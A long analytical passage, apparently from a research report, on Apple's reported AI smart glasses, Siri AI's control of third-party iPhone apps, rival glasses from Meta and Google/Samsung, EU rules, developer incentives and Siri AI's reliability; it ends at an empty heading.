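A light on the front shows when the glasses are in use or charging, and Apple is testing further privacy features. The light is meant for people nearby, who otherwise could not tell whether the cameras were on. 爱范儿 recalls that some owners of Meta's glasses have tried to cover the recording light, and that Apple has explored patents for a device that would restrict the camera if it detected that the light was blocked. Companies patent many ideas they never use, so the patents are weak evidence of what Apple will put in the N50.

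Apple employees call the glasses "AirPods for your face." The nickname is fairly accurate, because the glasses deliver most of their answers through audio. Employees also describe the sound as industry-leading, but this carries less weight because it comes from the company that makes the glasses.

Besides running errands in other companies' apps, Siri would use the cameras to identify a building or suggest a meal from the ingredients in a refrigerator. The glasses would translate signs and conversations, give directions, and handle calls (including FaceTime audio), messages, iPhone notifications, calendar entries, reminders, music and smart home devices. Apple could build most of these other features with its own apps and services. The glasses would therefore still be useful if few developers took part, but they would lack the feature that Apple reportedly plans to promote most.

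Many of these functions would also suit the AirPods with cameras, which remain on track for late 2027. 爱范儿 calls AirPods possibly the glasses' greatest competitor and wonders how Apple will explain the overlap. Gurman's report partly answers this. The glasses should have longer battery life and room for more sensors, and Apple thinks people might wear them all day. That may be more persuasive to people who already wear glasses.

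### Whether the cameras would take photos

Reports disagree about one basic function. In February, The Verge's summary of Gurman's reporting included a high-resolution camera for photos and videos. In April, MacRumors' *Apple's AI Smart Glasses Likely to Support Hand Gesture Controls* (2026), drawing on the site's own inside source, described two cameras. One would take photos and videos good enough to share on social media. The other, with a wider view and lower resolution, would read hand gestures and give Siri visual information.

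In November the claim was nearly the opposite. Inquisitr, citing AppleInsider's *Apple Glasses will not have Apple Vision Pro-style augmented reality* (2026), reports that the cameras would serve as sensors for AI and accessibility and would not take photos. Keverenge, 爱范儿 and 男子ハック leave this out, which is odd because it would be a large difference from Meta's glasses.

Apple may have changed its mind. An earlier 9to5Mac article recalls Gurman saying that Apple might not let the glasses take photos because of privacy concerns, but had not decided. The July reports described a team reconsidering its privacy features, and Adorno (2026), in *Apple Is Delaying Its Smart Glasses Reveal (For A Good Reason)*, mentioned the cameras as part of that work. If Apple decided against photos around then, that would explain why the reports differ, even if none of them was wrong.

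The difference may also be smaller than it looks. In *Apple will be launching its first pair of smart glasses next year*, 9to5Mac expects wearers to be able to ask Siri to save an image of something and remind them of it later. In November, 爱范儿 listed visual reminders among the planned uses. To do this, the glasses would have to capture and keep a picture, even if wearers couldn't use them to take holiday photos. "Will not take photos" could therefore mean only that the glasses have no camera feature for the wearer, and they might still store images. That would only partly reassure bystanders worried about being recorded.

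The evidence that the cameras won't take photos is fairly weak, and Apple could still change the plan before launch. The evidence that they will supply Siri with information is much stronger, because every version of the story from February to November includes that claim.

### The schedule

Gurman wrote on X that, as of November 15, Apple still aimed to unveil the glasses at its June 2027 developer conference and ship the first units by the end of that year. He said much of the hardware was largely final, but warned that late software made both dates uncertain.

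爱范儿 goes further and claims that the hardware team is just waiting for Siri. That is plausible, given the history of Siri's delays, but the other summaries mention only software, which could also mean the reduced visionOS 28 or whatever connects the glasses to the phone. If the late part is the app control that Apple is now testing with developers, outsiders can follow some of its progress. They would learn much less about a delay in the operating system of an unannounced product.

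The glasses would go on sale some months after the June unveiling, so developers who ignored the preview could start in June and perhaps still be ready. But if the software were delayed by several months, Apple would have to either ship glasses with few working apps or release them after the end of 2027.

### The report as evidence

Gurman's report relies on unnamed people describing a product in development. Inquisitr, Keverenge, Charlton and the others all depend on the same newsletter, so their coverage does not make the report more reliable. The April MacRumors article, however, cites the site's own source. It supports the existence of the project and the use of cameras for Siri, but contradicts the November account on photos.

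The descriptions of the hardware are probably accurate for the prototypes in question, since anyone who has handled one can see details such as the three-pin connector, but Apple might build the final product differently. The list of planned uses depends on what Apple intends, and the launch dates depend on work that Apple has not finished. Claims about motive, such as the reason for the preview, are the hardest for an outsider to check.

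Apple's public preview supports part of the story by showing that Apple is building the software the glasses would need and wants other companies to adopt it. The preview does not confirm that the glasses exist, and because it came out before the story, Gurman could have known about it without inside information.

His record on dates for these glasses is mixed. The table shows the timing that other outlets attributed to him.

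| When he reported it | Expected timing | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
| By spring 2025 | Debut in 2027 | Tom's Guide |
| Before 2026 | Release in 2026 | iDownloadBlog |
| February 2026 | Production from December 2026, launch in 2027 | The Verge |
| April 2026 | Unveiling in late 2026 or the first months of 2027 | eWeek |
| November 2026 | Unveiling in June 2027, shipping by the end of the year | Inquisitr |

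The forecast of a 2026 release looks wrong, since less than a month of the year is left and Apple has not announced the glasses. In an interview for Tom's Guide's *'Pull the rug out'*, Gurman said the plan "for some time" had been to introduce them in September or October. He probably meant 2026, since TechSpot's *Apple's smart glasses may be delayed as the company wrestles with privacy* (2026) reported in July that Apple had intended to introduce the N50 that year. Apple did not unveil the glasses in either month. Gurman's first forecast in the table was a 2027 launch, which is also his current forecast.

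A missed date can mean that Gurman's sources were wrong, or that they were right and Apple later changed its plan. The reports of trouble with Siri and privacy make the second explanation more likely, although they also rely on unnamed people. The distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to wait for the glasses. The unveiling has moved from autumn 2026 to June 2027, a delay of eight or nine months, and another delay of that length would move it to early 2028.

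## How rival smart glasses use phone apps

Apple reportedly believes the apps people already have on their iPhones will give its glasses a major advantage over rivals. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will be how Apple Glass will unseat Meta's smart glasses* (2026) compares the plan to CarPlay, which shows iPhone apps on a car's screen while the phone runs them. MacDailyNews' *Apple bets on Siri AI app integrations* (2026) expects the glasses to stand out because Apple's large developer base will make familiar apps controllable "from the start". Keverenge is more cautious because Meta and Google already offer or have demonstrated some voice-controlled services. On that view, Apple can win only by supporting more apps and doing more within each one.

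### Meta's glasses

Meta has the widest range of the three. Schoon's *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta introduced an audio-only pair and a third generation of its Ray-Ban glasses, with a slimmer design and longer battery life. Digital Matters' *What Are Meta Smart Glasses?* (2026) also lists Oakley models and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a screen in the lens and comes with a wristband. The Ray-Ban models with a camera and no screen are the closest to what Apple is reportedly building.

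Samsung and Google's new smart glasses work with almost any recent phone. They require at least Android 10 or iOS 14.4, both several years old (Keverenge, 2026, *Samsung and Google's new smart glasses support iPhones*).

Meta's glasses already work with Spotify and Audible, so a wearer can ask for music or an audiobook. Meta adds such services one company at a time, whereas Apple's App Intents lets any developer offer an action without first making a deal. Apple still sets the format and reviews the app.

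Meta announced a toolkit in September 2025 that lets other developers' phone apps use the camera, microphones and speakers in its glasses. Apple plans the reverse, with glasses that control phone apps through Siri AI. A cooking app built with Meta's toolkit, for example, could monitor a pan through the camera and tell the wearer when to turn down the heat. But in the toolkit's first version, developers could not add commands to Meta AI, the assistant in the glasses, so the wearer could not ask it to operate the cooking app. Meta may have loosened this restriction since.

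The iPhone imposes a stricter limit because Meta's companion software is an ordinary app there, and iOS keeps apps separate. Meta AI therefore can't open the Starbucks app and press its buttons, or call the app's Intents as Siri can. Android gives apps more freedom, but Meta depends there on rules written by Google, which now also competes in glasses.

Meta can bypass the phone's apps by connecting its servers to another company's servers. For example, the wearer would link a Starbucks account to Meta once, and orders would then go from Meta's servers to Starbucks's. This requires Starbucks's agreement and some engineering by both companies, which is manageable to arrange with a few large companies but much harder with thousands of small ones.

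Rival smart glasses seem to have too few uses. In *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them*, Sutrich (2026) calls the display glasses brilliant but finds "simply not enough to do with them yet". Adding a screen has evidently not solved the problem, and ordering coffee and booking taxis by voice might not satisfy Sutrich either.

Meta may also be working on something closer to Apple's plan. Keverenge writes that Meta has announced plans to bring Muse, an AI agent, to its glasses, but the linked article has "leak" in its web address, so the plans may not be official.

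### Google and Samsung's glasses

Google and Samsung call their product Intelligent Eyewear. Google makes the software and the Gemini assistant, Samsung helped build the electronics, and the eyewear companies Warby Parker and Gentle Monster made the frames (Brown, 2026, *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*). Samsung announced the glasses in July. Google opened pre-orders on November 12, three days before Gurman's report on Apple (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). Sales begin on December 10 in the United States and South Korea (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売*). The Warby Parker models start at $395 and the Gentle Monster ones at $449.

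Like Apple's reported design, these glasses have no display and rely on the phone for much of the computing. When a wearer takes a photo, for instance, the glasses send the raw data to the phone for processing.

#### How Gemini reaches Android apps

The easiest requests involve Google's own services. Brown mentions adding an event from a poster to Google Calendar and dimming the living-room lights through Google Home. Gemini can also text the wearer's wife without the wearer saying who she is, because it can access personal information through the phone.

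An assistant can control other companies' apps in two basic ways. The app can declare actions for the assistant to call, using App Intents on the iPhone or a similar system called AppFunctions on Android. Alternatively, the assistant can read the app's screen and tap the buttons as a person would. The second method needs little or no work from the app's developer, but the assistant may make mistakes if a menu is redesigned.

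Google has a help page on asking Gemini to handle multi-step tasks "in select Android apps", so Gemini can't do this in every app on an Android phone. Google has also demonstrated Gemini booking Uber rides and preparing DoorDash orders on its glasses, according to Keverenge, who does not say which method it used. These are nearly the same tasks as in Gurman's report, so Apple was not the first to have the idea.

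#### What reviewers saw

Reviewers who tried the glasses before orders opened mostly tested features other than phone apps. In *Samsung and Google’s Smart Glasses Are Meta’s First Real Competition*, Pero (2026) asked Gemini how to restyle a room and who had made a print on the wall, which it correctly attributed to Keith Haring. It also translated Brazilian Portuguese almost in real time and handled two people speaking different languages. Directions "seemed to work okay". The full title of *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation* (Schenck, 2026) adds that the writer wouldn't use the glasses to have a conversation.

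Brown had 30 minutes with finished units and ran into a small problem. When Brown asked "what is this thing?" about an object in view, Gemini replied that it didn't know what Brown was looking at. Google explained that the request had to tell Gemini to look, because Gemini uses the camera only when the wearer tells it to. The rule is sensible for privacy, but wearers have to learn how to phrase their requests.

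These sessions were short, and Google's staff at least partly guided them. They are decent evidence that translation and camera questions work, but say little about how well the glasses handle tasks in other companies' apps. Pero often felt the need to invent reasons to use the camera features, and thought the experience was a lot like wearing Meta's glasses.

#### With an iPhone

The glasses also work with the iPhone 13 Pro and later models, including some phones too old for Siri AI. At launch, the only Android phones they support are certain Pixel and Samsung Galaxy models, and the companies have promised news about other brands in 2027 and beyond.

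iPhone owners get less. At first they will have to do without Audible, the Aira service for people with impaired vision, and "certain app interactions", Keverenge reports. They also miss Guided Vision, in which Gemini describes what is in front of the camera. Android Authority's *Google’s Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (2026) gives ordering from a menu as one of its uses, but here Gemini helps a person read the menu and does not place the order.

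### Ordering a coffee with each

Suppose three people, each wearing one company's glasses, ask for a latte from Starbucks.

To order coffee from Starbucks, a wearer of Meta's glasses would probably have to take out the phone, because the only outside services Keverenge names are Spotify and Audible. If Starbucks and Meta connected their servers, the order could go through whether the wearer had an iPhone or an Android phone.

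What Google and Samsung's glasses can do here depends on the phone. On a supported Android phone, the closest match to this task is the DoorDash demonstration, since DoorDash delivers from cafés as well as restaurants. Google apparently called this "preparing" an order, which may mean that Gemini fills the basket and leaves the customer to pay. On an iPhone, ordering could easily be among the app interactions missing at first.

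The third person has to wait for Apple to release its glasses and for Starbucks to add the necessary action to its app. A developer can already test this kind of order with only a phone.

| Glasses | On sale in early December 2026 | Preview or demonstration | Planned or only reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The glasses, with Spotify and Audible | Toolkit for phone apps, first offered as a preview | Muse agent |
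| Google and Samsung | Orders only, with sales from December 10 | Uber rides and DoorDash orders through Gemini | Support for more phone brands from 2027 |
| Apple | Siri AI on the iPhone, but no glasses | Custom actions in the iOS 27.3 betas | The glasses, and ordering through apps such as Starbucks |

Google and Samsung seem closest to selling glasses that can complete a whole task, such as placing an order, through phone apps. Their glasses will go on sale about a year before Apple plans to release its own. But the companies have only demonstrated the feature so far, and ordering will probably work with only a few apps at first.

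### How much depends on control of the iPhone

Apple controls the iPhone's operating system and its rivals do not, so no other company's assistant can work with the phone's apps and personal data as Siri does. The apps themselves are not exclusive to Apple. Uber, Starbucks and OpenTable all offer Android versions, and these companies have every reason to let people use their services through any pair of glasses. The language model is not an obvious advantage for Apple either, because it built Siri AI's models in collaboration with Google.

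Apple's advantage over Meta looks large, and it rests almost entirely on Apple's control of the iPhone's operating system. Meta makes no phone operating system, so it has to negotiate with companies one by one or work within limits set by Apple and Google.

Apple's advantage over Google depends on which phone the wearer has. Google controls Android much as Apple controls iOS, and can build the same kind of link between its assistant and Android apps. Apple's position is much stronger among iPhone owners, but it has no advantage among Pixel owners because its glasses reportedly won't work with Android.

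The features Intelligent Eyewear lacks on iPhones are the best available evidence that Apple's rules limit rival glasses, because the glasses and the assistant are the same on Android. But those rules may not explain every missing feature. Audible has an iPhone app and already works with Meta's glasses, which Keverenge lists as compatible with iPhones. Its absence from Google's iPhone version looks more like unfinished work, or a choice by Google to favor Android, than something Apple prevented. The same could be true of some of the missing app interactions.

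Apple's control also has a drawback, because buying its glasses would tie the wearer to the iPhone. An owner of Meta's glasses could keep them after switching between an iPhone and an Android phone, and a household with both kinds of phone could share advice, and perhaps accessories, if everyone bought Meta's. The drawback matters less to Apple than it would to a company that sold only glasses, because a customer who stays with the iPhone for the glasses also buys their next phone from Apple.

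### European demands for access

If Apple's advantage comes from controlling the iPhone, a regulator could reduce it by making Apple share that control. The European Union has a law for this purpose, the Digital Markets Act. It places extra duties on large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including interoperability, which means letting other companies' products work with the platform.

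Apple challenged its gatekeeper designation in court and in July 2026 lost on the key points, which concerned iOS and the App Store, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026). Budington's *European Court* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the outcome and argued that users, not manufacturers, should decide which product serves them best.

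Meta is already trying to use these rules for its devices. When someone opens an AirPods case near an iPhone, the phone offers to connect the earbuds with a tap. *Apple doesn't want to share this AirPods feature with Meta* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Apple is building a similar process for Meta's devices under pressure from the EU and aims to deliver it in spring 2027. The two companies had spent months arguing over how Apple should do it, according to *Meta challenges Apple's plan for EU-mandated third-party device interoperability* (Mendes, 2026).

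This would make Meta's glasses easier to set up, but it would not let Meta AI order a latte. For that, Apple would have to let a competitor's assistant call the actions in other companies' apps, which is a much bigger concession than a pairing screen. Apple would probably object on privacy grounds. In December 2024, responding to a broader set of requests from Meta, it said that granting them all could let Meta read the messages and emails on a person's device. The objection has some force, because users have to trust an assistant a great deal to let it act in their apps. But it also suits Apple, which asks users to give Siri AI the same kind of access.

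Access granted under the EU's rules might not help Meta's customers elsewhere, since Apple could limit it to Europe. Apple also has less of an advantage to share in Europe for now, because Siri AI is not available on iPhones there. Tim Cook discussed that dispute with the EU's technology chief in June, according to *Tim Cook and EU tech chief hold virtual meeting over Siri AI* (Mendes, 2026). If nothing changes, European owners of Meta's glasses could get easier pairing in 2027 while iPhone owners there still lack Siri AI.

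## Whether developers will support the plan

Apple's control of the iPhone helps its glasses only if other companies let Siri AI act in their apps. The day after Gurman's report, iMore's *Apple’s rumored glasses need a Siri AI I can actually rely on* (2026) argued that this was far from certain. The App Store has more than two million apps, but they won't automatically be useful by voice, so the glasses may not be popular at first. iMore's editor compared the glasses to the iPhone Duo, Apple's foldable phone. Developers have increasingly updated their apps for its format, but many apps still fit it poorly.

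The Duo is a reasonable example of developers being slow to support new Apple hardware, although iMore offers an impression rather than a count. But adapting a screen layout is different work from declaring actions for Siri AI. If a coffee chain ignores the Duo, customers can still open its app and order, perhaps with some wasted space on the screen. Someone wearing the glasses probably can't order at all unless the chain has declared actions for Siri AI.

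However, supporting Siri AI may take less work than adopting a new layout, which can affect every screen in an app. A coffee chain could start with one or two actions, such as repeating the last order. Some companies can also adapt Intents they wrote for Shortcuts.

The Duo is least useful for judging companies' motives. A better layout takes some programming time and has no obvious commercial drawback. But letting people order through Siri AI changes how a company deals with its customers, so the company might refuse even if the programming took little time.

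### The case for taking part

Developers can support the glasses without relying on them to succeed, because they would not be writing a separate app for them. If Apple canceled the glasses, a booking action added to a restaurant app would still be useful to iPhone owners.

Several developers welcomed the preview. Steve Troughton-Smith, an independent developer quoted by Tsai, said Apple had basically implemented "exactly what I was looking for". He added that the text files in an app skill could guide other AI agents, such as Claude or Codex, so some of the writing might be useful outside Apple's products. Greg Pierce, who makes the writing app Drafts, called the change amazing and hadn't expected it before Apple's next developer conference.

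Anders Borum, who makes Working Copy, an app for managing code, was "extremely happy" except that he would like a way to offer an Intent only to Siri AI. An Intent often works well both as a step in Shortcuts and as a tool for Siri AI, but sometimes a developer wants a different one for each. Without a Siri-only option, people building a shortcut could presumably come across two similar actions and have to guess which to use. This untidiness seems unlikely to keep many developers away.

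These reactions are good evidence that Apple fixed a technical problem, since developers had complained for months about having to fit their apps to its Schemas. They are weaker evidence that developers will support the errands in Gurman's report, because Pierce and Borum sell tools to people who tend to like automation, and neither has a taxi or coffee business to protect.

Competition might persuade larger companies to support the plan. TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the podcast MacBreak Weekly, warns that apps that don't support Siri AI could become less relevant than rivals that do. Matthew Cassinelli, a Shortcuts expert who appeared on the show, advised developers to think of an app's menu bar as a list of possible actions and start with the most meaningful ones. The warning is most convincing where two companies sell nearly the same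 thing. If one food delivery app took orders by voice and another did not, some customers would switch, but a bank's customers are unlikely to move their accounts just because Siri can't read out a balance.

### Reasons to wait

*Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes* (Quintet, 2026) reports that Apple has not published the terms and usage policies for Siri AI experiences. A small developer may not mind, but a large company's lawyers will want to know what the company is agreeing to before it lets Siri AI take orders. The company can still build and test its actions in the meantime, and it can't release them before spring anyway.

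Daily limits on cloud processing are another uncertainty. Radar Digital reports that the limits vary with the complexity of the request, demand on the servers and other factors, and that Apple has not given a fixed number. Custom actions depend on those servers, so they could count toward a limit, though Apple has not said which ones will. A customer who reached the limit halfway through ordering dinner might well blame the restaurant's app. An iPhone user could finish the order by tapping, but someone wearing the glasses would have to take out their phone.

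Apple plans to sell expanded access to people who use its cloud features heavily, but has not announced a price. This could help developers, because their keenest customers would be able to keep ordering. It could also mean that fewer people use voice ordering than developers would expect from the number of compatible iPhones.

#### A possible commission

Some developers worry that Apple will eventually charge them. 9to5Mac's *Apple wants apps to integrate with Siri in iOS 27* relays a report by The Information, published before the June conference, that Apple had been encouraging Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, to work with the new Siri. Apple reportedly told some developers that it would charge no commission in the early stages but had not ruled one out for later. 9to5Mac found it hard to see how a fee would apply if the integration involved only App Intents.

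Apple might take a commission on purchases made through Siri, though there is no sign that it has decided to. It takes none now when someone uses an iPhone app to buy a physical product or a service such as a taxi ride, so this would be a new charge for companies such as Uber and Starbucks. Even a few percent of each sale could matter a lot to a business with thin margins. Companies have a reason to ask for a promise about fees before they join, because leaving would be harder once their customers were used to ordering through Siri.

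#### Where Siri AI is unavailable

Apple says it is talking to European Union authorities about bringing Siri AI to iPhones there, but has given no date. The writer Rui Carmo, whom Tsai also quotes, had no hope of using Siri AI on an iPhone in the EU and called Apple's invitation to developers "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous".

Carmo has a point, since Apple addressed its announcement to "any developer". A developer in Paris can still build for customers in the United States, but a company that takes bookings only for French restaurants would gain almost nothing from the work today. Large international companies are less affected. Uber's American customers alone can justify the cost, and if Apple reaches an agreement with the EU, the same actions could serve Europeans too.

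Language and age limits also reduce the audience. Quintet lists support for Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese as still to come, and children under 13 can't use Siri AI. The age limit matters for some games and school apps but hardly affects taxi apps.

#### Whether anyone will use it

OpenAI already has some experience with Siri, because Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI was disappointed with Apple's limits, which kept ChatGPT from using emails and other personal information. According to The Information, customers rarely used the feature.

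The comparison is imperfect because people who want ChatGPT have little reason to go through Siri when they can easily open its own app, which does more. Ordering coffee without touching the phone is a clearer benefit. Still, OpenAI's experience shows that a place inside Siri does not guarantee much use, even for one of the best-known apps.

### Companies that want to keep their customers

Developers' strongest reason to refuse is the fear of losing contact with customers. In *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple's new Siri AI* (2026), a New York Times article that The Star republished in September, mobile advertising analyst Eric Seufert says developers will ask how far Siri AI could weaken their relationship with consumers and hurt their business in the long run.

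A shop has reason to want customers to open its app. Someone who opens it to buy paper towels may see advertisements, notice a discount on soap and join a membership program. If they ask Siri instead, they just hear a price and say yes. The shop makes the sale but loses the chance to sell anything else, and the customer may begin to think of the purchase as something Siri did.

Amazon offered only minimal support for Siri AI when the article appeared. A request to order paper towels opened Amazon's app and searched for them, but did not place an order. This saves an iPhone owner a few taps but would be nearly useless to someone wearing the glasses, because the results would appear on the phone in their pocket. David Barnard of RevenueCat, which helps companies manage subscriptions, expects some developers to use Siri AI only to open their apps and others to support it as deeply as they can,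 but only the deeper support would be useful on the glasses.

Amazon, Google and Meta also have their own assistants to promote. In September, Gmail did not work with Siri AI, while Google let people search their Gmail by talking to Gemini. Meta gave Siri AI no access to WhatsApp messages. Apple had said in June that Siri AI could text a friend in WhatsApp, but Siri has long been able to send messages, and finding one requires Meta to share much more. With that level of support, someone wearing the glasses could perhaps dictate a WhatsApp message but not ask what a friend wrote last week.

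These examples come from before the preview, when Siri AI could handle fewer kinds of action, so Amazon may have lacked a suitable way to offer ordering. That explanation is less convincing for Gmail, because Apple had already said Microsoft Outlook would soon draft emails through Siri AI. Google and Meta declined to comment on their plans, and Amazon did not immediately respond.

Developers may refuse to support the plan because of privacy as well as competition. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, warned that AI assistants could leak people's private conversations through a security breach. A messaging company could therefore keep Siri out of its messages on principle, even if it had no assistant of its own to sell.

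#### Uber and OpenTable

Uber and OpenTable have been more willing to work with assistants. In January 2025 OpenAI named both among the companies it was working with on Operator, an agent that used websites on people's behalf. A month later Amazon introduced Alexa+, its rebuilt assistant, and promoted it partly with Uber rides and OpenTable reservations. Neither Uber nor OpenTable has announced support for Apple's glasses, but both have already accepted the idea of an assistant making bookings.

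Uber and OpenTable can support the plan more easily because Uber earns money when someone takes a ride and OpenTable earns money when restaurants fill tables, however the customer books. They would lose something if people stopped opening their apps, such as the chance to show an offer, but they would still make the main sale. According to The Star, actions that Uber and Lyft set up for the older Siri still work with Siri AI, so ordering a ride, one of the errands in Gurman's report, may need little or no new work.

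In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. Siri AI already works that way, so Amazon doesn't need to sue Apple and can just not offer Siri an ordering action. But Amazon's own assistant relies on Uber and OpenTable choosing to take part.

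### Earlier Apple products

The first Apple Watch apps are the closest precedent, because they also ran largely on the paired iPhone. Apple said there were more than 3,500 of them within days of the watch's release in April 2015. The App Store had about 1.4 million apps at the time, so only about 0.25% had Watch versions. In May 2017, AppleInsider noticed that Google Maps, Amazon and eBay had dropped their Watch apps, apparently without many people complaining.

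The Vision Pro also started with few apps. Apple counted more than 600 built for the headset at its release in February 2024, and more than 2,000 by that June. The headset could also run over a million existing iPhone and iPad apps, most without any work by their developers, though Netflix, YouTube and Spotify chose not to offer apps at launch. Siri AI has nothing comparable to start from except the actions that developers wrote for the older Siri.

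In both cases, developers had to decide whether to build for a device that few people owned. Siri AI already has an audience on the iPhone, so developers have more reason to support it than these precedents suggest. They may also have a stronger reason to refuse. Netflix could support the Vision Pro without giving Apple a new role between itself and its viewers, whereas a company that supports Siri AI lets Apple come between it and its customers.

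At least one large company, Spotify, adopted SiriKit soon after Apple allowed it to. SiriKit excluded music apps until iOS 13 in September 2019, and Spotify added support the following month. Spotify had wanted the feature all along, so its speed is weak evidence of how companies with doubts will respond. But the case shows that an app can lack Siri support because of Apple's restrictions as well as a developer's lack of interest, and the preview removes many of those restrictions.

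The number of compatible apps evidently did not decide how well the Apple Watch or the Vision Pro did. The watch became a great success although only a tiny share of the App Store's apps supported it, while the Vision Pro did not sell well despite its million compatible apps. Many people bought the watch for Apple's own features, such as notifications and fitness tracking, and Apple's glasses could succeed in the same way.

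### Why a few dozen apps may matter most

Apple says thousands of developers already have Siri integrations, but their apps are a small share of the two million in the store. For example, 9,000 developers with two apps each would account for less than 1 percent. The integrations also vary in depth, and some may only open an app at a particular page.

The percentage is misleading, though, because people use some apps far more than others. The two million include games, photo filters and apps that hardly anyone has opened in years, and few people would want to operate those by voice while walking. Suppose someone makes 20 requests a week to apps from other companies, and 16 of them involve the same five apps for messages, music, rides, coffee and food delivery. Support from those five would cover 80 percent of the requests, while support from 100,000 other apps might cover none.

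Apple also seems to have focused on popular apps. In August 2025, it was testing the new Siri with Uber, AllTrails, Threads, Temu, Amazon, YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and a few games, according to Gurman's reporting in MacRumors' *Apple Testing Revamped Siri With Apps Like Uber and YouTube* (2025). Three of the eight named apps belong to Meta. A year later, Amazon's support was minimal and Siri could not access WhatsApp messages, so inclusion in Apple's tests did not guarantee support.

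Some apps would also be missed more than others. Someone who can't get an Uber through Siri can try Lyft, but someone whose family uses WhatsApp can't switch to another messaging app alone. Restaurant booking apps fall in between, because many restaurants take online bookings through only one service. Apple could therefore do without several ride or delivery companies, but would have much more trouble replacing WhatsApp or Gmail for the people who depend on them.

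Even if a few dozen apps supported the glasses well, people would be unsure about the rest. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told the New York Times that patchy support is the worst outcome, because people who don't know what they can do end up doing nothing. Glasses without a display would make it harder to find out, since they have no row of icons to look through. Apple suggests that people ask Siri AI what each of Apple's own apps can do. If that also worked for other companies' apps, a wearer could check whether Siri can place a coffee order before they join the line.

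## Whether Siri AI is reliable enough

Even if every major app offered its actions to Siri AI, the glasses would be of little use unless the assistant chose the right action and carried it out correctly. In the headline of its response to Gurman's report, iMore complained that the glasses need a Siri AI "I can actually rely on". Before Apple announced Siri AI, 9to5Mac had already argued that making Siri smart enough was a far bigger challenge for the glasses than deciding whether they should take photos.

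Critics often mix complaints about what Siri AI can do with complaints about its reliability. Quintet (2026), in *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Satisfied With Siri’s AI Progress*, calls it "woefully underpowered" next to Meta's Muse and Grok Bot, which is a complaint about how much it can do. Reliability is how often it does those things correctly. Someone wearing the glasses would soon learn that Siri can't order from a particular bakery, and would stop asking. An assistant that gets the coffee order right on most mornings is harder to live with, because the wearer can't tell in advance which morning will go wrong.

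Glasses without a display make such errors harder to notice. On a phone, Siri AI can show the app, address and price for the user to check, but someone wearing the glasses knows only what Siri says. Siri might say "Your car is on its way" when the car is going to last week's address. The wearer could check on the phone, but then the glasses would save no effort. Other mistakes might go unnoticed until later, such as when the wearer arrives at a restaurant and finds there is no reservation.

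### What reviewers have found

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Siri AI's actions in other companies' apps. AI Strides' *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026), an article drafted with AI assistance the day after the developer preview opened, drew on ten news reports and found no independent measurements in them. A proper test of custom actions will be difficult before spring, when developers can first ship them to customers. For now, the evidence is journalists' accounts of their own use. Many of the journalists used test versions from before the September release, and few counted failures.

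The accounts are most favorable about Siri AI's ability to answer questions. Around the time of the release, TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* compared the two assistants on five tasks that its writer normally gave to ChatGPT's voice mode, and Siri did better than the writer had expected. *The New Siri AI*, an essay on Benjamin Mayo's website, calls the assistant strong on general knowledge and solid on questions about the user's own information. However, Herrera (2026), in *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*, describes the reviews as mixed overall and says that Siri AI lags well behind the leading chatbots. Good answers to trivia questions are also weak evidence that Siri can reliably order coffee, since it can answer them without choosing an app or changing anything.

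Siri AI has completed some fairly intricate tasks in Apple's own apps. RedShark News relays several successes from Gurman's first days with it in June. Siri moved a calendar appointment that Gurman identified only by the other person's name, renamed the event, and replaced a dial-in number with a street address. It also read an email on the screen of another company's app and created an event from it, but the event was created in Apple's Calendar. The same month, Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s own claims* repeated Apple's stage demonstrations with the writer's own data, including a question about concert tickets and a comparison of files on a Mac, and judged Siri AI "the real deal". Apple presumably picked demonstrations that it knew would work, so repeating them tests Apple's honesty more than Siri's ability to handle unexpected requests.

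Gizmodo found that Siri failed at a much simpler task, rotating a photo to the left, which Apple lists among the actions Siri can perform. When Gizmodo's writer asked for it, Siri opened the crop tool and said the writer could rotate the photo there. The same writer was impressed by how Siri handled requests with several steps, such as finding things a parent likes and then drafting an email about them. How hard a task is for a person is evidently a poor guide to whether Siri will manage it. At least Siri did not claim to have rotated the photo, and on a phone the writer could finish the job with a tap.

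There is much less evidence about other companies' apps. In June, Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* reported that task automation still worked only in Apple's own apps and described Gemini as far ahead. A month later, MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* gave technical problems in the beta and the lack of support for other companies' apps as reasons the writer could not yet adopt Siri AI.

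The most useful account since the release is *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* by Singh (2026), who uses an iPhone and a Pixel in India. Siri AI could run through the day's tasks in the to-do app TickTick and add new ones, without Singh having to name the app each time. On the Pixel, Gemini put a task meant for TickTick into Google Tasks without asking. Singh also used Siri AI several times a week to put groceries in the cart of Blinkit, a delivery service. The glasses would need to support this kind of real, repeated use. But Singh gives no count of attempts or failures, and the Blinkit example only involves filling a cart, which an iPhone owner can check before paying.

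Mayo's essay offers a possible explanation for these uneven results. If the necessary Intent exists, Siri can "pretty reliably" find and use it. If it doesn't, Siri can't help, even in Apple's own apps. On this view, many apparent failures of understanding are caused by missing actions. That would be good news for the glasses, because developers can add actions. However, Mayo wrote before the preview, when Siri AI had a small set of Apple's Schemas to choose from. Choosing correctly among dozens of custom tools described by many different developers may be harder.

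#### How much a small test can show

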